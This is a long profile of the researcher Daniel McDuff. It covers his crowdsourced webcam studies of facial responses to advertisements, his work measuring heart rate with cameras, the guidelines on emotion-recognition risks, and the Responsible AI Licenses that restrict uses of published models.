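# Daniel McDuff: research career from the MIT Media Lab to Google, and the Responsible AI Licenses

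## Career in outline, and the early research on facial responses to online video

Daniel McDuff is a computer scientist whose research measures emotion and health with ordinary cameras and wearable devices. He is also a leading author and organizer of Responsible AI Licenses, which let developers publish AI models while forbidding certain uses. In July 2026 he was a Senior Staff Research Scientist and manager at Google and an affiliate professor at the University of Washington, and had published more than 200 peer-reviewed papers, according to his speaker biography in the University of Waterloo's *Scaling Foundation Models & Agentic AI that Supports Healthy Living* (2026).

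McDuff earned a bachelor's degree and a master's in engineering at Cambridge. He then worked at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, according to the author note in McDuff, El Kaliouby and Picard's *Crowdsourcing Facial Responses to Online Videos* (2012). He went on to do a doctorate at the MIT Media Lab under Rosalind Picard, who founded the lab's Affective Computing group. Affective computing is research on machines that detect, interpret, respond to or simulate human emotion. In the Microsoft Research podcast interview *When Psychology Meets Technology with Dr. Daniel McDuff* (2018), McDuff said he had wanted to use machine learning for something more social than predicting stock prices, and that Picard's work with autistic people, many of whom find emotions hard to read, drew him to the lab. He defended his thesis on April 28, 2014.

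McDuff then worked at Affectiva as principal scientist and later as director of research. The company sells facial coding, which describes an expression by the facial muscle movements that make it up and can be done by hand or by software. By January 2017 he was a researcher at Microsoft and a visiting scientist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, according to a University of Washington speaker biography. In 2018 he was leading the development of affective computing technology at Microsoft Research, and he later became a principal researcher there. Much of his Microsoft work concerned the pulse. Photoplethysmography (PPG) measures the pulse from small changes in the light that skin absorbs or reflects as blood flows, and camera PPG does so from video, without touching the body.

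McDuff's bylines place his move from Microsoft to Google between June 2022, when a paper on licensing AI gave Microsoft as his employer, and July 2023, by which time he was first author of the protocol for a Google Health study. The protocol is listed in *Daniel McDuff*, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. At Google he works on foundation models (models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks) for wearable sensors. He also works on personal health agents, which are systems built on language models that answer a person's health questions using their own sensor and health data.

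The licensing work has run alongside these jobs and has its own terms. A behavioral-use clause is a license term that forbids or limits particular uses of the licensed software, model or data. A Responsible AI License (RAIL) contains such clauses and requires anyone who builds on the work to pass them on. An OpenRAIL is a RAIL that otherwise lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the licensed work.

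### Why laboratory studies of expression were small

McDuff's doctoral research began with a practical problem. To study how faces respond to a film or a commercial, researchers had to recruit, schedule and pay people, then sit them in front of a camera. Such studies rarely had more than 100 participants, and one of McDuff's own had 42.

Someone then had to code the video. The standard scheme is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), in which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen cataloged 44 "action units", each a distinct movement of the face. Unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, as in a smile, and unit 4 lowers the brow. Coders need almost 100 hours of training to be certified. Coding one minute of video takes an estimated one to three hours according to McDuff's 2012 paper, and five to six according to a later one.

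People also behave differently in an unfamiliar laboratory, among strangers, than they do at home, and this affects the measurements. The usual alternative was to ask viewers how they felt. This is cheap, but viewers answer afterward, and there is no record of which scene produced the feeling.

### The 2011 web collection

McDuff got around this by having viewers film themselves. On March 3, 2011, he, Picard and Rana el Kaliouby, a research scientist at the Media Lab, opened a website where anyone with a webcam could watch up to three Super Bowl commercials (for Doritos, Google and Volkswagen) while the site recorded their face. Forbes promoted the site on its first day. Viewers weren't paid, but within five seconds of a commercial's end they saw a graph of when they had smiled and how that compared with everyone else. In *Crowdsourced data collection of facial responses*, McDuff, Picard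 and El Kaliouby (2011) called the data collection the first of its kind.

Over 54 days, 16,366 visitors clicked on a video. Of these, 7,562 had suitable equipment and agreed to turn the camera on, and 5,268 watched to the end. The analysis included only recordings in which the software could find a face in at least 90% of frames, which left 3,268, or about one for every five clicks. The number of people recorded is unknown because viewers could return and the site stored no names. The recordings came from 1,495 distinct internet addresses.

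The software converted each video into a "smile track," a curve showing the probability of a smile, from 0 to 1, in each frame over the course of the commercial. For every frame, a tracker licensed from Google located 22 points on the face. The program then straightened the image, cut out the region around the mouth, and summarized its texture as a set of numbers. A classifier trained on thousands of labeled pictures used these numbers to estimate the probability. McDuff and his co-authors treated the height of the curve as the intensity of the smile, which is a reasonable shortcut, although strictly it is the classifier's confidence that the frame shows a smile.

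Researchers usually score such a detector by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen smiling frame above a randomly chosen frame without a smile. Random guessing gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. The smile detector scored 0.98 on a standard laboratory collection and 0.90 on webcam footage from a similar study. Faces filmed at home were smaller in the frame, turned further from the camera and much more dimly lit than the ones researchers had been training on.

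After each commercial, viewers could rate it "Na... Not my thing", "Meh. It was ok" or "Heck ya! I loved it!" For the first 5 to 16 seconds, depending on the commercial, the three groups smiled about equally. After that, the average smile tracks of those who loved it and those who did not differed significantly for 99% of the Doritos commercial, 95% of the Volkswagen one and 70% of the Google one. For two of the three commercials, viewers who found it "ok" smiled almost exactly like viewers who disliked it.

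These are differences between group averages, based only on viewers who answered the questions. On average, fewer than half answered each one. The "not my thing" group for Volkswagen had 35 people, compared with 461 who loved the commercial. People who turn on a camera to watch a famous funny commercial are presumably inclined to enjoy it. Self-selection may also explain why people who had seen the Volkswagen commercial before smiled more than first-time viewers. As McDuff and colleagues acknowledged, the commercial might grow on people, or those who watched it again might already have liked it.

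In a follow-up, *Predicting Online Media Effectiveness Based on Smile Responses Gathered Over the Internet*, McDuff, Demirdjian and colleagues studied individual viewers rather than groups. They used more than 1,500 of these responses to classify whether each viewer liked a commercial and wanted to see it again. They called the problem very challenging, partly because people differ so much in how they show amusement.

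### AM-FED, the public dataset

MIT and Affectiva could not share most of the 2011 videos, because viewers had agreed only to internal research. For 489 videos, about 7% of those recorded, viewers had also ticked a separate box on the consent form that allowed sharing with other scientists. McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2013) released 242 of these videos, totalling 168,359 frames, in *Affectiva-MIT Facial Expression Dataset (AM-FED)*.

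The dataset is valuable because of its labels. At least three FACS-trained coders labeled every video frame by frame, marking 14 kinds of facial movement along with smiles, head movements and places where the tracker had lost the face. Another trained coder then checked the labels. Affectiva's detectors, tested against these labels, scored an AUC of 0.90 for smiles, 0.72 for raising the outer eyebrow and 0.70 for lowering the brow. The test left out frames on which the coders were divided, so the detectors would probably perform worse on all webcam footage.

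Smiling was the only expression the software recognized well, and its weaker performance on eyebrows matters for what came later. The dataset could do little to improve recognition of other expressions because its subjects were watching comedy. Coders agreed on a smile in 37,623 frames, on a wrinkled nose (a component of disgust) in three, and on pulled-down lip corners in one.

The license allowed only research use and banned commercial use and redistribution, in line with what the participants had agreed to. A later extension, *AM-FED+*, raised the total to 1,044 videos, 545 of them coded by hand.

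### Predicting whether an advertisement works

Three funny commercials are weak evidence for claims about advertising. In the largest of the early studies, *Predicting Ad Liking and Purchase Intent*, McDuff, El Kaliouby and colleagues (2015) paid 1,223 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States about $8 each to watch ten commercials at home. The study used 170 commercials in total, mostly for pet food, sweets, rice and pasta. Three days beforehand, participants rated how likely they were to buy each brand. They rated how much they liked each commercial on a five-point scale straight after watching it, and answered the buying question again at the end.

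Affectiva's software analyzed videos of people watching commercials alone at home, scoring every frame for raised eyebrows, smiles, disgust and "valence", meaning how positive or negative the face looked overall. It detected no expression in 83% of the frames with a visible face, and none at any point in nearly half of the videos.

About 72 people saw each commercial, and averaging their responses produced curves with recognizable shapes even when most of the individual curves were flat. The researchers took the average, maximum, minimum and overall slope of each of the four mean curves, which gave 16 numbers per commercial. They trained a classifier on all the commercials but one, used it to predict whether the remaining one fell above or below the median, and repeated this for every commercial. Some versions also used the product category and the country. The AUC scores were as follows.

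| Outcome predicted | Face only | Face plus product and country |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, all commercials | 0.779 | 0.840 |
| Liking, amusing commercials only | 0.790 | 0.850 |
| Change in purchase intent, all commercials | 0.755 | 0.739 |
| Change in purchase intent, amusing commercials only | 0.647 | 0.781 |

The study's abstract reports 0.85 for liking and 0.78 for purchase intent, and attributes both to webcam facial responses. Both figures come from the subset of about 75 amusing commercials, and from predictions that also used product and country. The fairer figures for facial responses alone, across all commercials, are 0.78 for liking and 0.76 for purchase intent. These are still well above chance, but the purchase-intent results call for caution. Adding product and country made those predictions slightly worse across all commercials and much better for the amusing ones, as can happen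 when a model has only 75 or 165 examples to learn from.

The task was also fairly easy, because the model only had to sort commercials into a better-liked half and a less-liked half. It sorted about three in four correctly, but it could not estimate how much better liked one commercial was than another. Some of its errors were on commercials rated close to the dividing line of 3.44. One that drew many smiles was misclassified with an average rating of 3.36.

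Liking was almost unrelated to purchase intent, with a correlation of 0.07 across commercials. Smiling that rose steeply to a high peak predicted liking. Purchase intent seemed to depend more on timing, and was higher when the brand appeared just before the peak.

The selection of participants is also a problem. Of the people who started the survey, 48% had a working webcam, and about half of those were willing to be filmed, so 23.5% could continue. McDuff and colleagues balanced the sample by age, sex and income, but this did not correct for willingness to be filmed. If people who are comfortable on camera are also more expressive, the method will appear to work better in the study than it would on the general public. Afterwards, 71% of participants said they had behaved no differently from normal, though this is another self-report.

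The 2012 paper argues for reading faces partly on the ground that people's own accounts of their feelings are biased, and suggests that facial behavior may be a more accurate measure. Yet all of these studies try to predict people's survey answers. A model that does this can save the cost of a survey, but its agreement with the answers cannot show that faces are the more accurate measure.

### Debates, films and sales

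McDuff's 2014 thesis, *Crowdsourcing affective responses for predicting media effectiveness*, set this work in a larger program. The defense notice, MIT Media Lab's *Daniel McDuff Dissertation Defense* (2014), describes more than 20,000 video responses and the extension of the method from commercials to films and political debates. McDuff worked on the debates with el Kaliouby, Picard and E. Kodra. The title of their paper, listed on MIT Media Lab's *Daniel McDuff* page, indicates that the outcome was which candidate a voter preferred. Candidate preference is harder to read from a face than amusement at a commercial, because a smile during a candidate's answer may show approval or scorn.

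The thesis also tried to predict short-term sales, the one outcome that does not depend on what people say, but the results were weaker. Szirtes, Orozco and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral cues help predict impact of advertising on future sales*, reviewed two of McDuff's attempts, which used sales figures from the food company Mars, and called the results mixed. In one, facial responses predicted sales better than surveys did only after McDuff excluded the half of the commercials with average sales. In the other, predictions across four product categories were about as accurate as chance, and became moderately accurate once one category was removed.

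Szirtes and most of the co-authors worked for Realeyes, a competitor of Affectiva, so they had a reason to find fault. But the last author, Jeffrey Cohn, had sat on McDuff's thesis committee and co-written the 2015 study. The team also ran its own test on 147 newer commercials, again with sales data from Mars. Features closely modeled on McDuff's scored an AUC of 0.50 under one validation method and 0.58 under another, little or no better than chance. The team's own model, which tracked how quickly faces and heads moved near the end of a commercial, reached 0.75.

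The features were close substitutes rather than exact copies, and a failure to predict sales does not refute the success in predicting liking. But it weakens the commercial case, because advertisers pay for ads to increase sales. It is harder to explain why, in the Realeyes data, commercials that drew more "disgust" toward the end tended to sell better. It seems more likely that the software's label does not describe what viewers felt than that disgust sells pet food. That possibility bears on the wider dispute over whether anyone can infer emotion from a face.

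### Affectiva

Picard and el Kaliouby founded Affectiva to commercialize the Media Lab's work on emotion. In 2012 Picard was its chairman and chief scientist and el Kaliouby its chief technology officer, and both still held their MIT posts. The research was hard to separate from the company. Affectiva supplied the platform for the 2011 collection and the software that scored the faces, and by 2013 McDuff, still a student, was listing both MIT and Affectiva as affiliations on papers. Procter & Gamble, a very large advertiser, helped fund his doctorate. None of this was hidden, but the reports that facial coding worked came largely from people who were selling it.

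At Affectiva, McDuff built expression-recognition software and led the analysis of the company's collection of face videos. The collection had grown from thousands of recordings to examples from millions of people, enough to study how expression differs between men and women and between cultures. In 2015 Seth Grimes, an analytics consultant, asked McDuff where facial coding fails. McDuff said that it works best on people who sit fairly still and face the camera, and that the readings are hard to interpret without knowing what the person is looking at and who else is in the room.

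McDuff was nevertheless optimistic about demand, and told Grimes he expected almost all phone and computer operating systems to have some emotion sensing within five years. Three years later, by then at Microsoft, he said on the Microsoft Research podcast that there were still few real-life applications that really understood emotional cues.

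## Measuring the pulse with a camera, and setting limits on emotion recognition

At MIT, McDuff also worked on estimating a person's pulse from video. Researchers can measure the error in these estimates by comparing them with readings from a chest strap or finger clip, but they have no comparable way to check an estimate of what a viewer felt about a commercial.

### From skin color to heart rate

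Camera PPG works because blood absorbs green light especially well, so the skin reflects slightly less of it when a heartbeat fills the small vessels underneath. An ordinary camera can record this change, though people cannot see it.

In a single pixel, the camera's noise can be larger than the pulse signal. Software finds the face and averages the color of the skin pixels in each frame, which cancels much of the noise. At 30 frames a second, a 20-second video becomes three series of 600 numbers, one each for red, green and blue. These numbers change with the pulse, but also with anything else that alters the light, such as a turn of the head, a smile or a flickering lamp.

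The software next separates the pulse from the rest of the signal, which is possible because blood changes the three colors in different proportions than a lamp or a shadow does. It then measures how strongly the remaining signal repeats at each frequency and takes the highest peak in a plausible range, for instance 0.7 to 2.5 cycles a second. A peak at 1.2 cycles a second means 1.2 × 60 = 72 beats a minute. Motion is troublesome because someone nodding to music 1.2 times a second could produce a peak in the same place.

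Earlier attempts to measure the pulse with a camera needed manual work and worked poorly when there was movement. Poh, McDuff and Picard (2010), in *Non-contact, automated cardiac pulse measurements using video imaging and blind source separation*, automated the process with a basic webcam. Their program tracked the face and treated the three color channels as three recordings of the same sources, mixed in different proportions. It then used independent component analysis (ICA) to look for combinations of the channels that were as statistically unrelated as possible, one of which should be the pulse. The results agreed closely with an approved finger sensor, and the program could measure three people at once.

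A follow-up by Poh, McDuff and Picard, *Advancements in Noncontact Multiparameter Physiological Measurements Using a Webcam*, added breathing rate and heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between heartbeats. The MIT group also built a mirror that showed people their heart rate, using a camera hidden behind two-way glass.

McDuff, Gontarek and Picard instead tried a better camera in *Improvements in Remote Cardio-Pulmonary Measurement Using a Five Band Digital Camera*. In a study of ten people, recording extra color bands, particularly orange, brought the readings much closer to those of a contact sensor. But much of camera PPG's appeal is that people already own the camera, and McDuff's later work concentrated on software.

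### Neural networks and their training data

At Microsoft, McDuff turned to neural networks. Chen and McDuff (2018), in *DeepPhys*, trained one to go from video to pulse without the hand-designed steps in between. They started from a standard model of how skin reflects light, in which the color of a patch of skin at time t is

C(t) = I(t) × (s(t) + d(t)) + n(t)

Here I is the brightness of the light, s is the mirror-like reflection off the skin's surface, d is the light that has passed into the skin and back out, and n is camera noise. The pulse is mainly in d. Older methods assumed that the pulse adds linearly to the color, which is roughly true only when a person sits still in steady light.

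The network does not work from the raw colors alone. For each patch it also receives the change between two frames divided by their sum:

D = (C₂ − C₁) / (C₂ + C₁)

If a dim cheek goes from 100 to 101 and a brightly lit forehead from 200 to 202, dividing each change by the sum of the two values gives 1/201 and 2/402, which are equal. This removes the brightness differences caused by the lamp and the shape of the face, and leaves the proportional change. One half of the network uses these values to predict how the pulse signal is changing. The other half uses the ordinary picture to learn which areas give the most reliable signal. These were mostly the forehead, the earlobes and the arteries of the neck.

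Chen and McDuff tested the network on 25 people, whose tasks ranged from resting their chin on a support to turning their head in a random direction every second. The table gives average errors in beats a minute. The older method shown is the one with the lowest average error of the six they compared.

| Head movement | Best older method | DeepPhys, people new to it | DeepPhys, people also in its training data |
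|---|---|---|---|
| Chin on a rest | 1.50 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Steady turning, 30 degrees a second | 2.05 | 2.42 | 2.04 |
| Random turn every second | 6.11 | 5.59 | 1.78 |
| Average of all six tasks | 2.42 | 2.26 | 1.50 |

The abstract describes a significant improvement on all earlier methods. For people the network had never seen, it improved only slightly on the best earlier method, and not at all during the fastest steady head turn. The gains were large when the training data included other video of the same people, which a product would not normally have.

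Accuracy depended heavily on the training videos. A network trained only on videos of people with their chin on a rest was off by 13.9 beats a minute when tested on people turning their heads at random. Training on videos of random head turning gave good results in every test, including those with people sitting still.

With Xin Liu and Shwetak Patel of the University of Washington, McDuff then made the approach efficient enough to run on a phone. *Multi-Task Temporal Shift Attention Networks for On-Device Contactless Vitals Measurement* (Liu, Fromm and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that measured pulse and breathing together on a mobile processor at more than 150 frames a second, several times faster than most cameras record. The researchers had telehealth during the pandemic in mind.

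Varied training videos were still scarce. Real ones are expensive to collect and full of private information, and most public collections had fewer than 110 people. In *SCAMPS*, McDuff, Wander and colleagues (2022) instead generated 2,800 videos of artificial people. For each video, they created a pulse wave of between 40 and 150 beats a minute and used it to vary the skin color of a face drawn from 511 scans of real people. The chest and head move with the breath, and many videos also include head turns, facial movements or changing light. Synthetic videos are useful because the right answer is known exactly for every frame.

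In the first tests, a network trained only on the artificial videos had average errors of 5.4 and 4.6 beats a minute on two collections of real ones. CHROM, an older method that combines the color channels by formula, had smaller errors of 3.1 and 3.7. McDuff and colleagues presented their result as a starting point, and it did show that a network could learn something about real pulses from artificial videos.

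### How accurate is it really?

Comparisons like these are less reliable than they look. In *rPPG-Toolbox*, Liu, Narayanswamy and colleagues (2022) complained that many researchers had not released their code, had described their processing steps poorly, and had compared their results with published figures from different test videos. Researchers also calculated the "true" heart rate in different ways. The team, which included McDuff, therefore released shared software with six neural networks, six older methods and support for six public datasets.

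Errors for the same method on the same public dataset differ between two of McDuff's own papers. ICA, the technique from the MIT webcam papers, has an error of 4.4 beats a minute in the SCAMPS paper and 14.7 in the toolbox paper. For DeepPhys trained on the SCAMPS videos, the error is lower in the toolbox paper, at 3.1 compared with 5.4. The differences presumably come from processing choices, and they are larger than most of the improvements from new methods.

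The toolbox also made it easier to see how much accuracy depends on the test videos. One version of DeepPhys was off by 1.2 beats a minute on indoor webcam videos, but by 16.9 on phone videos in which people walked, talked and turned their heads under various kinds of light. No method had an error below 9 on the phone videos, and the worst exceeded 22. In 2018 McDuff had said on the Microsoft Research podcast that the technology was typically accurate to within one or two beats, but that movement and changing light made measurement harder.

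### The 2025 smartphone study

The best evidence on everyday use comes from a Google study with 18 authors, including McDuff. Poh, who was first author on the 2010 paper, was one of the study's leaders. *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that records eight seconds of video from the front camera when someone unlocks their phone. A network estimates the heart rate and gives each estimate a confidence level, and the system discards estimates with low confidence. On days with at least 20 usable readings, the system combines them into a resting heart rate, giving more weight to those with higher confidence.

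Liao and colleagues developed the system on 225,773 videos from 495 people and tested it on 185,970 videos from 205 others. Of the people tested, 104 came to a laboratory and 101 used their own phones for about a week while wearing an electrocardiogram (ECG) chest strap. About a third of each test group had the darkest skin tones, which earlier studies had often neglected. Melanin absorbs light, so a camera gets a weaker pulse signal from darker skin.

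In everyday use, the average error was 6.1% per person, within the 10% that an American industry standard allows for consumer heart-rate monitors. Individual readings were less precise, with about 95% falling within 11 beats a minute of the ECG. The results differed by skin tone, which participants reported on the ten-shade Monk scale.

| Everyday use | Lightest (shades 1–4) | Medium (5–7) | Darkest (8–10) |
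|---|---|---|---|
| Videos that gave a usable reading | 58% | 45% | 25% |
| Average heart-rate error | 5.0% | 5.1% | 7.8% |
| The same, in beats a minute | 3.7 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| Resting heart-rate error, beats a minute | 3.7 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Liao and colleagues describe the measurements as equitable, which they defined in advance as no group's error being more than five percentage points worse than everyone else's. The error for the group with the darkest skin was 2.75 points worse, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 4.70. The system met their definition, but the interval excludes zero, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

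The top row of the table shows the more serious problem. The system rejected three in four videos from people with the darkest skin, and the error figures cover only the videos it accepted. These people would need more than twice as many recordings as people with the lightest skin to get the same number of readings. For this group, the error in resting heart rate missed its target of under five beats over the whole test, but met it from the third day onward, as readings accumulated. Liao and colleagues suggest recording more often when the signal is weak, which would use more battery and film people more. They also could not rule out that differences in phones, lighting or activity explained part of the gap.

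Even so, this is a clear advance. In an earlier analysis they cite, older methods had an error of 13.6 beats a minute for the darkest skin type and around 3.4 for the others. However, the reference for resting heart rate was a Fitbit, Google's own product, which also only estimates heart rate. The correlation with an ECG taken lying down was 0.73, lower than the 0.87 with the Fitbit.

The system was still a research project in June 2026, according to Sood (2026), in *Google wants your phone to track your heart rate*.

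### Systems that respond to emotion

At Microsoft, McDuff also worked with colleagues including Mary Czerwinski and Javier Hernandez on a larger project to build systems that sense a person's emotional state, using the pulse as one input, and adapt to it. On the Microsoft Research podcast, McDuff argued that a machine makes a user's frustration worse when it fails to notice it. McDuff also cited research in which people preferred robots that apologized, even when those robots were no better at their task.

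That finding is a little worrying, since it means good manners can cover for bad work. McDuff warned that people might trust a machine too much because it seemed emotional, and did not expect machines ever to feel emotion as people do.

The proposed uses included warning air traffic controllers or share traders that they were too stressed to work safely. Another project, CardioLens, put camera PPG into an augmented-reality headset. The wearer could look at someone and see their heartbeat, along with changes in stress inferred from heart rate variability. McDuff hoped surgeons might use it to check blood flow.

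Critics have two main complaints about this kind of technology, the first of which is scientific. In a 2019 review, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues argued that facial movements do not reliably reveal what a person feels. People often do not scowl when they are angry, and they also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Expression also varies with culture and situation. A program could therefore detect every scowl and still be wrong about anger. The same objection applies to accurate pulse measurement, because fear, delight and climbing stairs can all raise the heart rate.

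The second complaint is about surveillance. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) lists pseudoscience, invasion of privacy, and exploitation of vulnerable groups among the criticisms of commercial and government uses of emotion recognition. Camera PPG adds to the privacy concern because few people know that a camera can take their pulse. McDuff and colleagues gave the same warning when they released SCAMPS, and said researchers should always obtain consent.

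### What the guidelines settle

McDuff's fullest answer came in 2021, in a paper with Czerwinski, Picard and others. Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues, in *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications*, set out 12 guidelines under four headings:

- **Communication.** Developers should not treat a prediction as the truth about someone's feelings. They should describe the system in specific terms and be open about its purpose and limits.
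- **Consent.** Users and bystanders should opt in before any measurement, understand what happens to their data, and be able to refuse without losing an opportunity such as a job.
- **Calibration.** The training data should represent the people the system will measure, with results broken down by group. The system should allow for individual differences and let users correct it.
- **Contingency.** People should be able to delete their data and complain to someone accountable. The system should detect conditions unlike those it was trained for.

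Hernandez and colleagues accept most of the critics' scientific objections in the paper. They show a photograph of Serena Williams's face that software would probably label as anger, though the full picture shows her pumping her fist after a victory. They add that no algorithm could really know how Williams felt without asking her, and that even her answer might be unreliable. McDuff's remedy in 2018 was to add context and combine the face with voice and language. That should produce better guesses, but it does not provide a right answer to check them against.

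The guidelines recommend making weaker claims. Software could label a picture "downturned mouth" rather than "sad person", or tell users that their physiology has changed and let them decide whether they are stressed. CardioLens displayed changes in stress, which is too strong a claim by that standard. Weaker claims meet the scientific objection to the label but do little about how people use it. An employer who buys software to detect downturned mouths in job interviews presumably still wants to judge candidates' emotions.

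The guidelines are clear about how a responsible developer should handle covert measurement. Including bystanders is important because the person a CardioLens wearer looks at has not chosen to put on a headset. The Google phone study followed similar principles. Participants reviewed their videos before uploading them, and Liao and colleagues proposed that a finished system ask for explicit consent, process video on the phone, and measure only a face that the phone recognizes as its owner's.

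Consent is weaker where one side has power over the other. When the podcast host asked why anyone would want their boss to monitor their face, McDuff described the benefits to workers and teams. Pressed on safeguards, he said that people should choose to switch sensors on and be able to turn them off. The 2021 paper goes further and acknowledges that a request from a manager or professor may be coercive, but it does not say that employers and schools should not use the technology. For hiring and exam monitoring, where free choice is hard to guarantee, it suggests using emotion recognition to assist the interviewer or proctor, which does not help a candidate who cannot safely refuse.

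Hernandez and colleagues advise developers to consider whether emotion recognition is the right tool at all, but they do so in the discussion, not in the 12 guidelines. *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021), which sets out 50 ethical considerations, puts the question of why to automate first, which seems the better order. Hernandez and colleagues also report no test of whether following their guidelines reduces harm, although they criticize an earlier checklist because it was unclear how its authors had evaluated it.

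The largest gap is enforcement. In 2018 McDuff accepted that both social norms and regulation had a role, but he preferred to concentrate on norms because he thought an engineer could influence them every day. However, norms only affect people who care about them. According to the 2021 paper, companies sell emotion recognition as a service for others to build into products, and the experts who understand its limits usually can't control how those customers use it. McDuff's work on licensing is an attempt to give developers some of that control.

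## Responsible AI Licenses: restricting how published AI may be used

The RAIL Initiative, the group of volunteers behind the Responsible AI Licenses, points out that a program that helps diagnose cancer can also become part of a surveillance system. The volunteers worried that developers who could not control their work might stop sharing it.

### Who started it

The RAIL Initiative's *Announcing the RAIL License Generator* dates the group's first licenses to 2018, while ScanCode LicenseDB's *Responsible AI Source Code License* dates version 1.0 of the source-code license to February 12, 2019. Both dates are probably right in a sense, because the founders spent most of a year in discussion with Christopher Hines, the lawyer who wrote the first two licenses, before they published anything, according to VentureBeat's *RAIL debuts license agreements for the responsible use of AI*. The founders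 had met in a program for younger researchers run by the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. VentureBeat names Danish Contractor of IBM Research as a cofounder and also quotes Hines, Julia Haines of Google, and Brent Hecht of Northwestern University.

VentureBeat mentions researchers from Microsoft, where McDuff then worked, but does not name him. He may have been involved from the start, but this is weak evidence for calling him a co-founder. He later helped organize a November 2020 symposium on AI licensing and spoke there on health, sensing and privacy, according to the RAIL Initiative's *AAAI Spring Symposium 2020* (2020). By 2024 he and Contractor were co-chairs of the initiative, according to VentureBeat's *New open license generator helps ensure responsible AI use*.

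The first licenses covered healthcare, justice, media and surveillance. The founders had in mind violations such as an insurer using a fitness-tracking app to raise customers' premiums, an example close to McDuff's own field. Hines expected several legal challenges.

### The argument for a license

*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) made the full case for such licenses. Companies and governments had by then published dozens of ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them, which led to fears of "ethics washing", in which a company adopts principles for show. Courts can enforce legislation, but legislation is slow, and lawmakers often have no direct experience of computer science. The paper's example of delay is the US Federal Trade Commission's lawsuit against Facebook, filed in December 2020 over conduct that included buying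 Instagram in 2012.

Developers could also hold their work back. OpenAI at first released only a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared abuse. A license lets developers publish their work and still restrict some uses. They can do this under existing contract and intellectual property law, without waiting for others to act.

Licenses can also deal with flaws that only the developer knows about. IBM had published a fact sheet for a weather model that was trained on data from the northeastern United States and forecast very badly elsewhere. Contractor and colleagues wrote a sample clause that forbids using the model outside that region. No legislature would pass such a law, and this seems to be the strongest part of their argument.

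### Following one clause

To show that ethical principles can become contract terms, Contractor and colleagues took several from the Montreal Declaration, a statement on AI ethics. One is that AI must not imitate or alter a person's appearance or voice to damage their reputation or manipulate others. In the matching term of the sample license, the user agrees not to "imitate or alter a person's likeness, voice, or other identifiable characteristics" to damage that person's reputation.

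The clause is narrower than the principle because it leaves out manipulation. It would not cover a swindler who clones a woman's voice to get money from her parents, since the swindler is not trying to damage her reputation. Another clause in the license, which bans confusing people about whether they are dealing with a machine, might cover this case. Still, a precise clause is more useful than a broad one. The license for JSON, a common data format, requires people to use the software "for Good, not Evil", and Contractor and colleagues observe that most users can convince themselves they are not evil.

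Suppose a university lab publishes a voice-cloning model under the sample license. A start-up fine-tunes the model (trains it further on the start-up's own data) and sells the result as an app. A customer then uses the app to fake a recording of a mayor taking a bribe.

The start-up may have broken the license before the customer did anything, by leaving out the restrictions when it passed the model on. If it posted its version publicly, anyone, including the lab, can discover this by reading the license file. A later version of the RAIL Initiative's *FAQ* advises the lab to write to the offender first, then to ask the hosting platform to take the model down, and to sue only in exceptional cases. The lab's claim is clearest here because the start-up took the license directly from the lab. The lab could sue for breach of contract, infringement of its intellectual property, or both.

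If the start-up did pass the clause on, the customer is the one in breach. A start-up that runs the app on its own servers can see what customers make, close an account, and sue over its own terms of service. But it has little commercial reason to look, and it can't see what customers make if the app runs on their phones. The lab can't see this in either case. The lab's claim against the start-up is now weak, because the sample license covers use by the licensee and by third parties under the licensee's control, which does not obviously include a paying customer. Its claim against the customer is also uncertain, since the customer may never have seen the lab's license.

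The mayor is most likely to notice the recording and has the best reason to act, but has not signed any of these agreements and probably cannot sue under them. The mayor can report the recording to the lab or the start-up, if anyone can tell which model produced it, and otherwise has to rely on ordinary defamation law.

So the license works better against a business that omits a clause than against the person who does the harm. The sample license gives the lab other remedies, such as disabling the software, demanding the return of every copy, and posting a notice of the violation on its website for a year. Only the notice looks practical once a stranger has downloaded the model.

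The licenses can also leave unclear how hard a business in the middle of the chain must work to stop its customers from misusing the AI. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's commentary on a widely used OpenRAIL, Mitchell (2023) asked whether AI developers want to fight abuse or "just not feel bad about enabling it".

### The 2024 study

The licenses spread when developers of well-known models adopted them. BigScience, an open research collaboration, wrote one for its language model BLOOM and then a general version for any model. The image generator Stable Diffusion used a variant that dropped two of the restrictions. Another variant no longer required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version of a model, because some had read this as forcing them to accept updates that made the model worse. In April 2023 AAAI, a large society of AI researchers, began offering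 authors who publish with it a RAIL for their code and models, according to its *RAIL License* (2023).

In *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (2024), McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues counted the licenses used on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. In January 2024, the site had 174,163 model repositories with a license. Of these, 38.1% used Apache, a traditional open-source license, and 24.0% (41,700) used RAILs, up from 1% in September 2022 and 10% in January 2023. McDuff and colleagues separately counted another 3,566 repositories under Meta's Llama 2 license, although it also has behavioral-use clauses.

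This was fast growth, but one popular model can produce thousands of licensed descendants, because anyone who adapts a model under a RAIL has to keep the restrictions. The figure of 41,700 therefore doesn't show how many developers decided to restrict their work. Text-to-image models were the most common kind under a RAIL, which McDuff and colleagues attribute to Stable Diffusion. RAILs ranked fourth by downloads, behind Apache, MIT (another open-source license) and Creative Commons.

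The researchers also compared 77 clauses from seven licenses and sorted them into 22 restrictions. The published tables include an eighth license, from the software company Databricks. Almost all the licenses forbade discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and most protected privacy. Fewer dealt with medical or military uses. Four licenses forbade using an unaccredited system to give medical advice, except in supervised research or under a medical professional's oversight.

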